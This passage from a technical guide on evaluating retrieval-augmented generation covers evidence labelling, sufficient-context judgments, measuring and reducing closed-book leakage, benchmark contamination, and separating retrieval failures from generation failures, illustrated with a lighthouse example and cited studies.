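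Answer-string match needs no labelled passages, which makes it popular for datasets that contain only questions and answers. For the lighthouse, it would accept a passage about a railway that opened in 1887 and reject one that says keepers lit the lamp "the year after the great storm of 1886". *Evidentiality-guided Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2021) looked at 20 Natural Questions items for which one of the top three passages contained a gold answer. In six of them, the passages with the answer string gave no evidence for the answer. Chang, Shen and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison in *Lightweight Chunk Selection for Mobile Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They asked GPT-5.1 whether each retrieved passage held enough evidence to answer the question, and answer-string match agreed with its labels on 78% of passages. Answer-string match is even less reliable when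 the answer comes from a chart or a calculation. In the study by Yuan and colleagues, none of the evidence pages contained the answer string for 46% of the questions.

The choice of test can change which component appears to be at fault. Semnani and Pandey (2020), in *Revisiting the Open-Domain Question Answering Pipeline*, point out that answer-string match overestimates recall when the answer is a common phrase. When they counted retrieval as successful only if it returned the paragraph the SQuAD question came from, their system answered almost as many questions as there were successful retrievals. They concluded that the generator was not the bottleneck. But this stricter test ignores other paragraphs that give the same answer, so it probably makes the retriever look worse than it was.

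A gold passage that contains the answer string does not always support the answer. Setiawan manually checked 200 sets of gold passages that all contained a gold answer and found that 4% did not support it. In another 8%, the answer was there but easy to miss.

### Sufficient context

Labelling whether passages contain enough information to answer a question requires a definition of "enough". Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call the passages in a prompt sufficient if the question has a plausible answer given the information in them. The labeller does not need a gold answer, so a live system can use the same test.

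The definition includes rules for difficult cases:

- **Several facts.** The reader may combine facts from different passages but may not assume a connection that they do not state. "Bob's mother was born in New York" does not show where Bob was born. It becomes sufficient if the passages add that Bob's mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.
- **Ambiguous question.** The passages must both separate the possible readings and answer them. If the question is which sport Mia plays, passages saying that Mia from New York plays basketball and Mia from California plays volleyball are sufficient.
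- **Ambiguous passages.** "Ali lives in Paris" does not show which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. A further sentence about Ali taking a train from Paris to Marseille settles it.

Under this definition, passages can be sufficient but wrong. If the tourist leaflet says that keepers lit the lamp in 1886, the leaflet alone is sufficient context for the lighthouse question, even if that date is wrong. The definition suits a live system, which has no gold answer to compare with. An evaluator who has a gold answer should check whether the passages support it, and record separately whether any passage gives a different answer.

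Joren and colleagues labelled 115 difficult question–context pairs by hand and tested five automatic labellers on them.

| Labeller | Needs the gold answer | Accuracy | Share of sufficient contexts found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, with one example in the prompt | No | 93.0% | 93.5% |
| FLAMe, a 24-billion-parameter grading model | No | 87.8% | 93.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, instructions only | No | 87.0% | 87.1% |
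| TRUE-NLI, trained to check whether a text implies a claim | Yes | 82.6% | 72.6% |
| Answer-string match | Yes | 80.9% | 75.8% |

The best labeller was right on 107 pairs (93%), and answer-string match was right on 93 pairs. With so few pairs, the labeller's accuracy has a margin of error of almost 5 percentage points.

Even a recent model can have trouble telling sufficient passages from similar but insufficient ones. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, gave a frontier model the same task on six datasets. They paired a sufficient set of passages with an insufficient one, for example by replacing a needed passage with a related one, and measured how often the model rated the sufficient set higher, counting ties as half. The model scored 0.784, where guessing would score 0.5. In 1,796 pairs from MuSiQue, a dataset of questions that need several facts, both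 sets contained the answer string, so answer-string match would have scored 0.5. The model scored 0.730 on those pairs. These scores are not comparable with the 93%, which is the accuracy on single contexts.

### Right answers from insufficient passages

Joren and colleagues then used their labeller to sort the answers of four 2024 models on three datasets. When the context was insufficient, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still gave correct answers 35% to 62% of the time. The researchers think parametric memory explains most of these answers, but not all, because the models also got some questions right that they had missed in a closed-book run. Some may have been guesses, which have a 50% chance of being right on a yes/no question. In other cases, the passages supplied one fact the model lacked and the model knew the rest. One question depended on recognising that the video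 game *Mickey's Safari in Letterland* belongs to the Mickey Mouse series, which the passages did not state. Sometimes the labeller or the grader was wrong.

The Google product that Do Rosario and colleagues tested in 2026 also often gave correct answers that were not in its documents, so a correct answer is poor evidence that the retriever succeeded.

The models also gave wrong answers when the context was sufficient, and did so more often than they abstained. In some cases the passages contradicted the gold answer. In others the model had all the facts but failed to combine them or do the arithmetic. Joren and colleagues could not find the cause of many of the errors.

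The models abstained less often when given passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 18.6%. Forcing a system to abstain whenever the labeller finds the context insufficient would also discard the correct answers it gives in those cases. Joren and colleagues instead combined the label with the model's confidence to predict which answers were wrong. Among the answers given, this raised the share that were correct by 2 to 10 points.

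### Writing the instructions for a content label

A judge that can answer the question from memory may wrongly report that the passages contain the answer. The prompt in *S2G-RAG* (2026) tells the judge to mark the passages insufficient if they lack needed facts, even if it can answer without them, and to list those facts. Chang and colleagues asked about one passage at a time and told the judge not to infer anything. This works for a question that needs one fact, but it would reject every passage for the keeper question, because no single passage gives the keeper's age.

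For an evaluation with gold answers, the judge should see all the retrieved passages together:

```
Use only the passages below. Ignore anything you remember.

1. Taken together, do the passages establish one of the gold answers?
   SUPPORTED, PARTLY or NOT_SUPPORTED
2. Which passages supply the evidence?
3. Which needed facts are missing?
4. Does any passage give a different answer to the question? YES or NO

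Question: In what year did keepers first light the lamp of the
Port Ellery lighthouse?
Gold answers: 1887; March 1887
Passage 1: ...
Passage 2: ...
```

If the leaflet is passage 1 and dates the first lighting to 1886, the judge should return SUPPORTED, name passage 2, list nothing as missing and answer YES to the last question. The judge's prompt should not include the generator's answer, which could influence how the judge reads the passages.

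### How better retrievers make gold labels worse

Content labels take more work than gold labels, so many evaluators treat the passages as insufficient if the top k contain no gold passage. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (Kochergin and Konovalov, October 2026) tested this shortcut with four retrievers of increasing quality on 858 questions from RECOR, a set of conversations in which later questions depend on earlier ones. Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, decided whether each retriever's top five passages supported the reference answer fully, partly or not at all.

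| | BM25, latest question only | BM25, whole conversation | Several BM25 searches with expanded queries | The same plus an embedding model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nDCG at 10 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| No gold passage in the top five | 72% | 35% | 23% | 18% |
| Top five lack the answer, according to phi-4 | 45% | 18% | 8% | 5% |
| Precision of "no gold passage" | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

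The precision in the last row is the share of cases without a gold passage in which the answer was missing, excluding cases that phi-4 labelled "partly". The shortcut was right about two thirds of the time with the weakest retriever, but only one time in ten with the strongest.

A good retriever has few real misses but still finds useful passages that nobody has labelled. For the third retriever, phi-4 found 30 real misses and 133 false ones. In one false miss, the question was why glucose meters detect glucose but not other sugars, and the retriever returned a passage explaining that the meter's enzyme reacts only with D-glucose. The dataset marks that passage as irrelevant, although the gold passage contains the same text word for word. Under the shortcut, a generator would lose credit for answering correctly from that passage and gain credit for abstaining.

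Strong retrievers would look better than they are if phi-4 accepted any passage on the right topic, so Kochergin and Konovalov checked for this in several ways. A program that only compared wording found near-verbatim copies of a gold passage in 1.6% of the weakest retriever's supposed misses and 16.4% of the third retriever's. Six other labellers all found the same decline, including Claude Opus 5.5, whose blind audit of 250 cases showed precision falling from 0.70 to 0.21.

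They also gave the judges passages that the best retriever had found for a different conversation. Phi-4 accepted 4.1% of these sets and Qwen3-14B accepted none, but four smaller models accepted 7% to 31%. This control is easy to pass. Chen, Hua and Xiao found that counting shared words separated answerable questions from unrelated ones almost perfectly on SQuAD (a score of 0.993), but scored only 0.573 when annotators had written the unanswerable questions about the same passage. The control can therefore rule out a judge that accepts everything, but not one that accepts on-topic passages too readily.

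In the strongest check, the generator Qwen3-4B answered 62% to 67% of the questions correctly from the passages in false misses, 23% to 30% from passages that phi-4 judged insufficient, and 1% with no passages. Passages that lacked the answer would be very unlikely to raise accuracy this much.

These checks support the direction of the result better than its exact size, because the labellers often disagreed on individual cases. Phi-4 and the Claude audit had a kappa of only 0.38 on the three labels. The effect may also be smaller for ordinary factoid questions than for conversational ones, which share a topic, so a gold passage for one question often answers another. RECOR also contains added passages that resemble the gold ones but supposedly lack the answer, and these accounted for 41% of the third retriever's false misses. When Kochergin and Konovalov discounted every false miss that came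 from the same conversation's material, precision still fell from 0.89 to 0.45. On MTRAG, another conversational dataset, where people chose the gold passages and nobody added misleading ones, precision fell from 0.72 to 0.50.

The effect in a private archive probably depends on how often its documents repeat the same facts. Cho and Lee found far more repeated facts in company filings than in Wikipedia, so the shortcut should be much riskier for filings.

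### Labelling evidence so that it stays valid

Before anyone labels a passage, the evaluator should store a dated copy of the documents and of the plain text extracted from them. Otherwise the labels can stop matching the documents. In *PageRecall* (2026), some labels referred to a document revision that was no longer available, so the system found the right item but gave the wrong page. Semnani and Pandey had a different copy of Wikipedia from the one used for SQuAD, so they had to match paragraphs by approximate similarity. When the documents change, the evaluator should save a new version of the collection and recheck the labels in the changed documents.

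The next step is to label the evidence by its character position in the text. A label such as "harbour report, characters 8,410 to 8,450" still points to the same text after a developer changes the passage length, whereas "harbour report, passage 12" does not. *LegalBench-RAG* (Pipitone and Houir Alami, 2024) stores evidence this way for 6,858 questions about legal documents totalling 79 million characters. If the sentence does not name the lighthouse, the label needs a second span for the heading that does.

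A program can then find the passages that contain the evidence, whatever the passage length, but the rule for partial matches needs care. *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026) counts a passage if it covers at least half of the evidence span, or if at least 80% of the passage lies inside the span. *Parser, Chunking, and Embedding Interactions in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) counts a passage if it contains at least 80% of the words in the evidence, which allows for small differences in how software extracts text. Both rules would accept a passage that breaks off after "Keepers first lit the lamp in March", which contains seven of the eight words in the evidence but not the last, which is the answer. For factoid questions, it is safer to mark the shortest text that establishes the answer and require a passage to contain all of it.

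The most lenient rule gives every passage the label of its document, as *Benchmarking Google Embeddings 2 against Open-Source Models for Multilingual Dense Retrieval* (2026) does. A retriever could then be scored as correct on the lighthouse question for returning the harbour report's page on mooring fees.

Positions in the text also allow a fair comparison of passage lengths. Chroma counts tokens instead of passages. If the evidence is 20 tokens long and the retriever returns five 200-token passages that contain all of it, token recall is 100% and token precision is 20/1,000, or 2%. If the five passages were 100 tokens each and still contained all the evidence, precision would double to 4%.

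Near-duplicate passages need merging because they distort recall. The LINE test cuts conversations into overlapping stretches and counts each stretch with the same message as a separate gold passage, which its developers warned could affect recall. If three overlapping passages contain the sentence about the lamp, a retriever that returns one of them has a recall of 1/3, although the other two would add nothing. Putting all three in one group solves this. To find copies, Kochergin and Konovalov looked for passages that shared at least 80% of their eight-word sequences with a gold passage, or that had a similar overlap in five-character sequences. The evaluator should also check that the copies give the same answer, since two annual reports may differ only in the figure that the question asks for.

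The last step is to find the evidence that the question writer did not label, by pooling passages in much the same way as answers:

1. Run several different retrievers, including BM25 and at least one embedding model, and collect the top 20 passages from each.
2. Set aside the passages that already have labels, and merge near-duplicates.
3. Have an LLM judge assess the others against the gold answer, without showing it which retriever found them.
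4. Have a person check a random sample of the verdicts and every case in which two judges from different companies disagree.
5. Add the accepted passages to the question's labels, and store the rejected ones.
6. Whenever a new retriever returns passages that nobody has judged, judge them before calculating its score.

The sixth step matters because most scoring scripts treat an unjudged passage as irrelevant.

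A cheap model can do the first round of judging. Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, looked for relevant passages that training datasets had wrongly marked as irrelevant. GPT-4o-mini flagged at least one such passage for 32,184 of 58,568 Natural Questions items. GPT-4o then reviewed the flagged items and confirmed 19,199, or 33% of the total. This saves money because the expensive model sees only part of the data. However, any relevant passage that the cheap model rejects is lost, so it is better to choose a first model that misses few relevant passages, even if it flags too many others.

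### Scoring a passage by the answer it produces

Evidence labels describe the text, whichever generator reads it. Salemi and Zamani (2024), in *Evaluating Retrieval Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, proposed a method called eRAG that uses the generator itself as the labeller. For each retrieved passage *d*, the evaluator gives the generator M the question *q* and that passage alone, and grades the answer against the gold answer *y*:

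label(d) = grade(M(q, {d}), y)

If the generator answers 1886 from the tourist leaflet and 1887 from the harbour report, the leaflet gets 0 and the harbour report gets 1. The evaluator can then calculate the usual retrieval scores from these labels.

Salemi and Zamani measured how well different labels predicted answer quality when the generator received 50 passages from BM25. The table gives Kendall's tau between the share of retrieved passages labeled positive and answer quality.

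| Source of the labels | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| eRAG | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Answer-string match | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Dataset's gold labels | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| LLM judge (Mistral 7B) | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.00 |

The gold labels were at a disadvantage because every passage from a gold article counted as gold. The LLM judge was a small model that assessed whether each passage was relevant, a looser test than whether it was sufficient. eRAG also had the advantage of using the same generator and grading rule as the final answers.

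eRAG scores each passage separately. For the keeper question, no passage produces the right answer on its own, so eRAG would give 0 to both the harbour report and the parish register. Its predictions also became weaker as the number of passages grew, which Salemi and Zamani attribute to this separate scoring, since the generator uses all the passages together.

The other problem is parametric memory, which lets a generator answer some questions without any passages. The generators in this study had 60 million and 220 million parameters, and much larger current ones can answer many more questions this way. If a generator has memorized the lighthouse's date, it could answer 1887 when given a passage about mooring fees, and that passage would then count as evidence. The evaluator can run the generator closed-book first and calculate eRAG labels only for the questions it gets wrong. This may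 leave few questions from a public set but should leave most of those about a private archive.

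## Testing whether the questions need retrieval

Leakage is the share of questions that the generator answers correctly in a closed-book run. When leakage is high, a retriever can miss the evidence for many questions without lowering the score much, because the generator can answer them from parametric memory.

Suppose the generator answers 90% of questions correctly when it has the right passages. Retriever A finds those passages for 90% of questions and retriever B for only 60%. The table shows how each system's accuracy depends on how often the generator still answers correctly when the retriever fails.

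| Correct when retrieval fails | Accuracy with A | Accuracy with B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 81% | 54% | 27 points |
| 60% | 87% | 78% | 9 points |
| 75% | 88.5% | 84% | 4.5 points |

The difference equals the gap between the retrievers (30 points) multiplied by how much the right passages raise the generator's accuracy. In the last row, that is 30 × (0.90 − 0.75) = 4.5 points. With 100 questions, the margin of error on such a difference is about 7 points, so the evaluator could not tell that A is better.

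Leakage is only an estimate of the first column, because a generator with passages in its prompt may not use what it knows. In Cho and Lee's test, GPT-5 Mini answered 73.7% of the Wikipedia questions closed-book and 80.8% with retrieved passages, averaged over nine retrievers. But when a retriever missed some of the evidence for questions the model had answered closed-book, the model got only 9.6% of them right, mostly because it abstained. On company filings, statutes and patents, it got about half of such questions right. High leakage therefore means that memory could be hiding retrieval failures, but how many it hides depends on the generator and the prompt.

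### Measuring leakage and the gain from gold passages

The evaluator needs a closed-book run to measure leakage and a gold-context run to measure accuracy with perfect retrieval, both with the same generator, questions and grader. The gain from gold passages is the gold-context accuracy minus the closed-book accuracy, and it estimates how much a perfect retriever could add. If a generator answers 20% of the Port Ellery questions closed-book and 90% from the gold passages, the gain is 70 percentage points.

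A small gain in accuracy from adding the gold passages may mean that the generator can already answer the questions without them, or that it cannot answer the questions even with them. The evaluator should therefore report accuracy with and without the passages, along with the gain.

The closed-book prompt has to ask for a best guess, because a model may otherwise decline questions it could answer. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the SimpleQA Verified test of Haas and colleagues on new models, found that Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions when given only the question, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. In August 2026 Epoch AI added an instruction that wrong answers carry no penalty and that a guess is more useful than "I don't know". Across the models it retested, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%. In *From Crawled to Published* (2025), a model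 without passages got nothing right on any of the test sets until the prompt pushed it to guess. It then answered 67% of a set of HotpotQA questions correctly, but almost none of a set about financial figures.

One closed-book attempt per question is enough to estimate the leakage of a large set, because lucky and unlucky answers roughly cancel out, but it is not enough to tell whether the generator knows a particular fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) uses eight responses per question because a single response can misclassify a fact by chance. If a generator answers a question correctly on 30% of attempts, three attempts all fail 34% of the time (0.7³), and eight all fail 6% of the time.

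The more attempts a model gets, the more likely it is to answer an easily guessed question correctly by chance. A model that guesses at random on a yes/no question will be right at least once in eight attempts 99.6% of the time. Recording the share of correct attempts is therefore better than counting a question as known after one success. *When to Trust Context* (2025) collects 32 responses per question and calls a fact "highly known" if at least 85% are correct and "maybe known" if at least 30% but less than 85% are correct. For a yes/no question, the lower threshold would have to be well above 50%.

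### What entity replacement did in SeedRG

In May 2026, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation*, measured leakage on three public datasets and tried to remove it. They used HotpotQA, the similar 2WikiMultihopQA, and QASC, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Their method, SeedRG, rewrites existing items so that they concern people and places that do not exist:

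1. A language model extracts a graph from the question and its passages, with the entities as points and the facts as links between them.
2. The model proposes a new name for each entity. The new name must be of the same type, such as another composer for a composer, and unlikely to be in any model's memory.
3. A program applies the same replacements to the question, the gold answer and the passages.
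4. The program extracts the graph again and discards the item if its structure has changed.
5. A model attempts the new question three times without passages. If any response contains the gold answer, the program rejects the item and tries other names.

One original question asks for the nationality of the lead singer of the Hurlingham Reggae Band. In the new version, the band is Mellow Vibes Harmony and the answer changes from "Italian-Scottish" to "Galician-Welsh".

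The table shows accuracy before and after replacement. The last column is the gain from gold passages, in points.

| Model | Dataset | Closed-book | Gold passages | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | HotpotQA | 50.0% → 1.4% | 83.8% → 43.2% | 33.8 → 41.8 |
| GPT-5 | 2WikiMultihopQA | 62.9% → 11.4% | 82.9% → 57.1% | 20.0 → 45.7 |
| GPT-5 | QASC | 75.0% → 14.0% | 93.0% → 85.0% | 18.0 → 71.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | HotpotQA | 45.9% → 13.5% | 93.2% → 73.0% | 47.3 → 59.5 |
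| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2WikiMultihopQA | 38.6% → 12.9% | 92.9% → 78.6% | 54.3 → 65.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | QASC | 82.0% → 17.0% | 99.0% → 86.0% | 17.0 → 69.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | HotpotQA | 31.1% → 4.1% | 81.1% → 51.4% | 50.0 → 47.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2WikiMultihopQA | 40.0% → 5.7% | 81.4% → 57.1% | 41.4 → 51.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | QASC | 77.0% → 16.0% | 98.0% → 92.0% | 21.0 → 76.0 |

Leakage fell sharply in every row. QASC questions have eight options, so the remaining leakage of 14% to 17% on that dataset is close to the 12.5% expected from random guessing. The abstract reports a reduction of 78% or more, but for Claude it was 71% on HotpotQA and 67% on 2WikiMultihopQA.

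Accuracy with the gold passages also fell in every row, by almost half for GPT-5 on HotpotQA. Liu and colleagues' main comparison reports only the closed-book accuracy and the gain, and because the gain rose, this drop is easy to miss. They argue that the check in step 4 keeps the difficulty the same, but accuracy fell even though the graphs stayed almost identical, so the check cannot be enough.

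Some of the drop is expected, since GPT-5 could no longer rely on memory when it misread a passage. The replacements may also have damaged some items, for example by leaving an old name in one of the passages. But Claude answered 73% of the new HotpotQA items correctly, so at least that share must be answerable, and GPT-5 answered only 43% correctly. GPT-5 may have abstained more often, or the grader may have rejected more of its answers. Reading the failed answers would show which.

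Liu and colleagues also say that SeedRG reveals differences between retrieval systems that the original questions hide. GPT-5's results on HotpotQA support this. Four systems scored between 83.8% and 86.5% with the original questions, and between 29.7% and 47.3% with the new ones. On 2WikiMultihopQA, however, the gap between the highest and lowest scores was wider with the original questions (18.6 points) than with the new ones (10.0). The test has only 74 items from HotpotQA and 70 from 2WikiMultihopQA, so many of these differences amount to a few questions.

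SeedRG did much better than the simplest alternative, having a language model write new items from scratch. The prompt specified unfamiliar entities and questions that need the passages, but GPT-5 still answered 19% to 39% of the items closed-book. One item was about the nationality of the director of *Pan's Labyrinth*.

### Five remedies and their costs

| Remedy | Why it lowers leakage | Main cost |
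|---|---|---|
| Drop the questions that the generator knows | It removes them directly | Fits one generator and concentrates faulty items |
| Use documents newer than the training data | The generator has not seen them | Few questions, which expire with the next model |
| Use private documents | No public training text contains them | Outsiders cannot check or repeat the test |
| Invent the entities | The generator has no memory of them | Can damage items and make retrieval harder |
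| Put placeholders where the answers were | The remembered answer is now wrong | Also tests whether the generator trusts the passage |

Removing the questions that one generator already knows leaves a set that is harder for that generator than for others, which may know different questions. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, using 18 language models of that time. They used each model in turn to remove easy questions from four datasets, then tested all the models on the remaining questions. The ranking changed depending on which model did the filtering, and that model's score fell more than the others' did. The remaining questions also included an unusually high share on which annotators had disagreed.

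Questions with wrong gold answers also pass this kind of filter, as the review of SimpleQA suggested. If 30 of 1,000 questions have wrong gold answers and the generator knows 70% of the other 970, dropping the known questions leaves 291 sound questions and all 30 faulty ones. The error rate rises from 3% to 9%. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found an extreme case in GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, where the share of faulty questions was higher than the error rates of the leading models.

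It is usually better to keep every question and label it as known or unknown for each generator. An evaluator comparing retrievers can then report accuracy on the unknown questions separately. Comparing two generators requires a common set of questions, such as those labeled unknown for both.

**Newer documents.** Developers publish a knowledge cutoff, the date at which a model's training data ends. *BioStudyBench* (2026) tests eight models with cutoffs between September 2025 and June 2026, and takes its questions only from biomedical papers that first appeared after June 2026. Papers often circulate as preprints before a journal publishes them, and checking for preprints excluded 95 candidates. Models told to ignore whatever they learned after a certain date still use that knowledge, so the instruction is not a substitute for newer documents.

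Only a few months of documents are newer than the training cutoffs of the newest generators. *ORQA* (2026), a set of questions about professional work, had too few items from after the latest models' cutoffs to measure those models' scores precisely, and a separate set from newer sources is planned. *AntiLeakBench* (2024) builds such questions automatically by finding facts that changed after the cutoff, collecting documents that support the new values, and generating questions from them.

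A new document can also repeat old facts. If the harbour authority publishes a history of Port Ellery in 2027, the year of the first lighting will still be 1887. The evaluator therefore has to check that the fact itself is new and also do a closed-book run. Some leakage may remain even then, because a model can guess from older facts, as some probably did with the new Minecraft pages.

Some evaluators instead compare a model's accuracy on questions from before and after its cutoff, and treat a drop as a sign of leakage. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) show in *Test of Time* that the result depends on how the questions are written. They had a language model write 1,643 multi-step questions from mathematics and physics papers, and eight models scored an average of 2.2 points higher on questions from after their cutoffs (95% interval 0.6 to 3.8). When the questions asked models to fill gaps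 in the abstracts of such papers, accuracy mostly fell after the cutoff, by 3.5 to 5.3 points in one set of tests. A question set that shows no drop may still contain facts the generator knows. For factoid questions, a closed-book run tests this directly.

**Private documents.** A company's internal archive should have very little leakage, but the generator may already know the content of other specialised documents. Without any passages, GPT-5 Mini answered 42.3% of the finance questions that Cho and Lee tested. Those questions came from the annual reports of six technology companies, including Apple and Nvidia, which anyone can read online. It also answered about a quarter of the questions on US law and on patents. The main disadvantage of a truly private set is that nobody outside the organisation can examine the gold answers or repeat the result. The evaluator should also check whether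 the generator's provider may train on the prompts, since that would eventually put the archive in the generator's memory.

**Invented entities.** Renaming has to be consistent to work. For *SynthWorlds*, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) built two versions of a collection of about 6,300 documents, one with real names and one with invented ones. When Toronto became Metrovale, the University of Toronto became the University of Metrovale. They tested six models on 1,200 questions that each need several facts, with every question written in both versions. Closed-book token F1 was about 20 with real names and close to 0 with invented ones. When the models received the gold documents mixed with irrelevant ones, they did at least as well with invented names as with real ones. Replacing names therefore need not make documents harder to read, which suggests that the large drop in SeedRG came from how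 the replacement was done.

However, the retriever, which used a language model to build and search its index, found fewer of the right documents in the world with invented names. This kind of test may underestimate a retriever that will mostly search for real, well-known names, but it may be fair for an archive full of local names like Port Ellery.

Closed-book runs can also miss partial knowledge. If a question needs two facts and the generator already knows one, it may fail without passages but succeed with only half the evidence. *REALHOP* (Tao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by deleting one piece of gold evidence at a time. Among HotpotQA questions that three 2026 models had answered correctly with all the evidence, the deletion prevented a correct answer only 16.6% of the time. Deleting a similar amount of background text barely changed accuracy.

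Tao and colleagues then rewrote 790 MuSiQue questions with invented entities and added a false trail for each step, such as a nephew whose manuscript is in a different museum from the son's. After this, deleting one piece of evidence prevented a correct answer 94.4% of the time, up from 27.4%. With all the evidence, the models still answered 68.5% to 83.5% of the new questions correctly. They averaged 87.4% on the originals, but the false trails were meant to make the questions harder.

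**Placeholders.** The evaluator can change only the answer instead of renaming everything. *PRGB Benchmark* (Tan, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) replaces the answer in each document with a placeholder, fills it with several values of the same type in turn, and averages the scores. In the lighthouse item, the date in the harbour report could be March 1874 in one run, March 1891 in the next and March 1903 in the third. A generator that uses the report will give three different years, while one that answers 1887 from memory will be wrong each time. Using several values also reduces the effect of lucky guesses on the score.

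The method keeps the real names, so the questions remain close to what users would ask. But changing a value can make the rest of the document inconsistent. Tan and colleagues first tested several strong models on the gold documents alone. More than one model failed on about 30% of the items, which people then had to check and correct.

The other difficulty is that the passage now contradicts the generator's memory. *Quantifying Prior Dominance in RAG Systems* (Or, 2026) replaced answers in this way and reports that GPT-4o-mini overrode the passage in 47.1% of cases. It counted an override whenever the model gave the original answer an average probability above 5% per token, so the model may often have written the new answer anyway. Even so, a low score on a placeholder test could come from a generator that favors its memory over the passage, as well as from one that reads the passage badly.

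The effect grows with the size of the contradiction. In *LastingBench*, Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025) rewrote the evidence to contradict a model's memory as strongly as possible, in one example changing Dubai to Mars. Models scored lowest on these versions, higher on versions with a randomly chosen new answer, and highest on the originals. Plausible values are therefore safer. Evaluators who use placeholders or invented entities must also check the grader, since some LLM judges reject answers that match an invented gold answer.

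### Why public question sets age

A public question set can start with low leakage and leak more as new generators appear. MuSiQue was designed in 2021 so that models could not answer without the text, but Gu and colleagues note that Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 model, reaches an F1 above 26% on it with no documents. Questions tied to a date have the same problem. *FrontierFinance* (2026) fixes each question to a specific day, and its developers expect future models to answer from memory once training data includes that period. Tan and colleagues point out that choosing obscure facts only delays the problem, because later models train on more text and learn more of those facts.

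Training data may also include the test items themselves. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) gave four models a few solved examples and a question, and let them continue writing past the answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 85.4% of the OpenBookQA test questions word for word, with their answers, although none of these were in its prompt. The other three models reproduced none. When the researchers marked every reproduced item as wrong, ERNIE's average across 20 test sets fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first place to last.

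On TriviaQA, a set of factoid questions, no model reproduced more than 0.3% of the items. The test counted only exact matches of whole items, so this is a lower limit on how many the models had memorized. The result still suggests that models answer trivia questions without passages mainly because they know the facts, which rewording the questions would not change.

### Refreshing a set while keeping scores comparable

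The evaluator should repeat the closed-book run whenever the generator changes. If leakage has risen so far that a better retriever would barely change the score, the set needs new questions. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) explains that replacing questions also changes the mix of easy and hard ones, and therefore the score. A system that answers 95% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones scores 84.5% on a set that is 70% easy and 74% on a set that is 40% easy.

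A few precautions keep the versions comparable:

1. Use the same writing rules, document types and share of each question type in every version.
2. Keep one complete reference system, with a generator whose weights the evaluator has stored, and run it on both the old and the new version.
3. Compare its closed-book and gold-context accuracy on the two versions. A large change in the second suggests that the new questions are harder or contain more faults.
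4. Report each new system's score next to the reference system's score on the same version.

Suppose the reference system scores 72% on the old version and 66% on the new one. A new system that scores 75% on the new version is 9 points ahead of the reference, though comparing its score with the old 72% would suggest a lead of only 3. The 9-point lead also depends on the mix of questions, because the new system may be better only on the hard ones. The evaluator can allow for this by calculating accuracy for each question type and combining the results with fixed weights.

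Generating questions automatically lets an evaluator measure how much the choice of questions affects results. Liu and colleagues generated the 2WikiMultihopQA set four times, and the same retrieval systems came out best and worst each time. An evaluator with several versions can average over them and keep one unpublished to test later generators.

Scores that cannot be linked in this way should be retired. Epoch AI retired its old scores when it added an instruction telling models to guess, because those scores partly measured how willing each model was to answer.

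## Attributing wrong answers to retrieval or generation

Suppose the system wrongly dates the lighthouse to 1902. The run log and a content label show whether the retrieved passages gave the right year, but not whether the generator would have answered correctly with better passages or with none. To find out, the evaluator runs the generator several times on the same questions, changing only the passages.

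### Four runs on the same questions

Besides the closed-book run and the gold-context run, the evaluator does two more:

- **Own-retrieval run:** The generator gets the passages that the system's retriever found, as in normal use.
- **Distractor run:** The generator gets the gold passages, plus enough passages without the answer to fill the usual *k* places.

A gold-context run is easier than normal use, so the evaluator also needs the distractor run. If the retriever returns five passages and only one is gold, the generator has to ignore the other four. *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) added distractors to the full set of gold passages for MuSiQue questions. One distractor lowered answer quality by 13.5% on questions that need three facts and by 14.4% on questions that need four. The drop was larger on questions that need only two facts, and a second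 distractor increased it further.

The distractors should be the retriever's highest-ranked passages that lack the answer, because random passages are easier to ignore. The instruction and the grader should stay the same in every run that includes passages. The table shows how to interpret the results for one question.

| Own-retrieval run | Retrieved passages sufficient | Gold-context run | Distractor run | Likely cause |
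|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | No | Right | Right | Retrieval failure |
| Wrong | No | Right | Wrong | Retrieval failure, and the generator is easily distracted |
| Wrong | No | Wrong | Wrong | Both components, or a fault in the gold answer, gold passages or grader |
| Wrong | Yes | Right | Right | Generation failure specific to this prompt, such as a passage with a conflicting answer |
| Wrong | Yes | Right | Wrong | Generation failure due to the surrounding passages |
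| Wrong | Yes | Wrong | Wrong | Generation failure, or a fault in the gold answer or grader |
| Right | No | Right | Right | Retrieval failure hidden by memory or a guess |

If the closed-book answer was right and the own-retrieval answer is wrong, the passages led the generator away from something it knew.

When a question fails even with the gold passages, the evaluator can give the same passages to two or three other strong generators. If they all give the same answer and it differs from the gold answer, the gold answer is probably wrong. A person then has to read the failed questions. Because a generator can fail by chance, the evaluator should repeat the runs before assigning a cause to any single question.

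### A worked example with 400 questions

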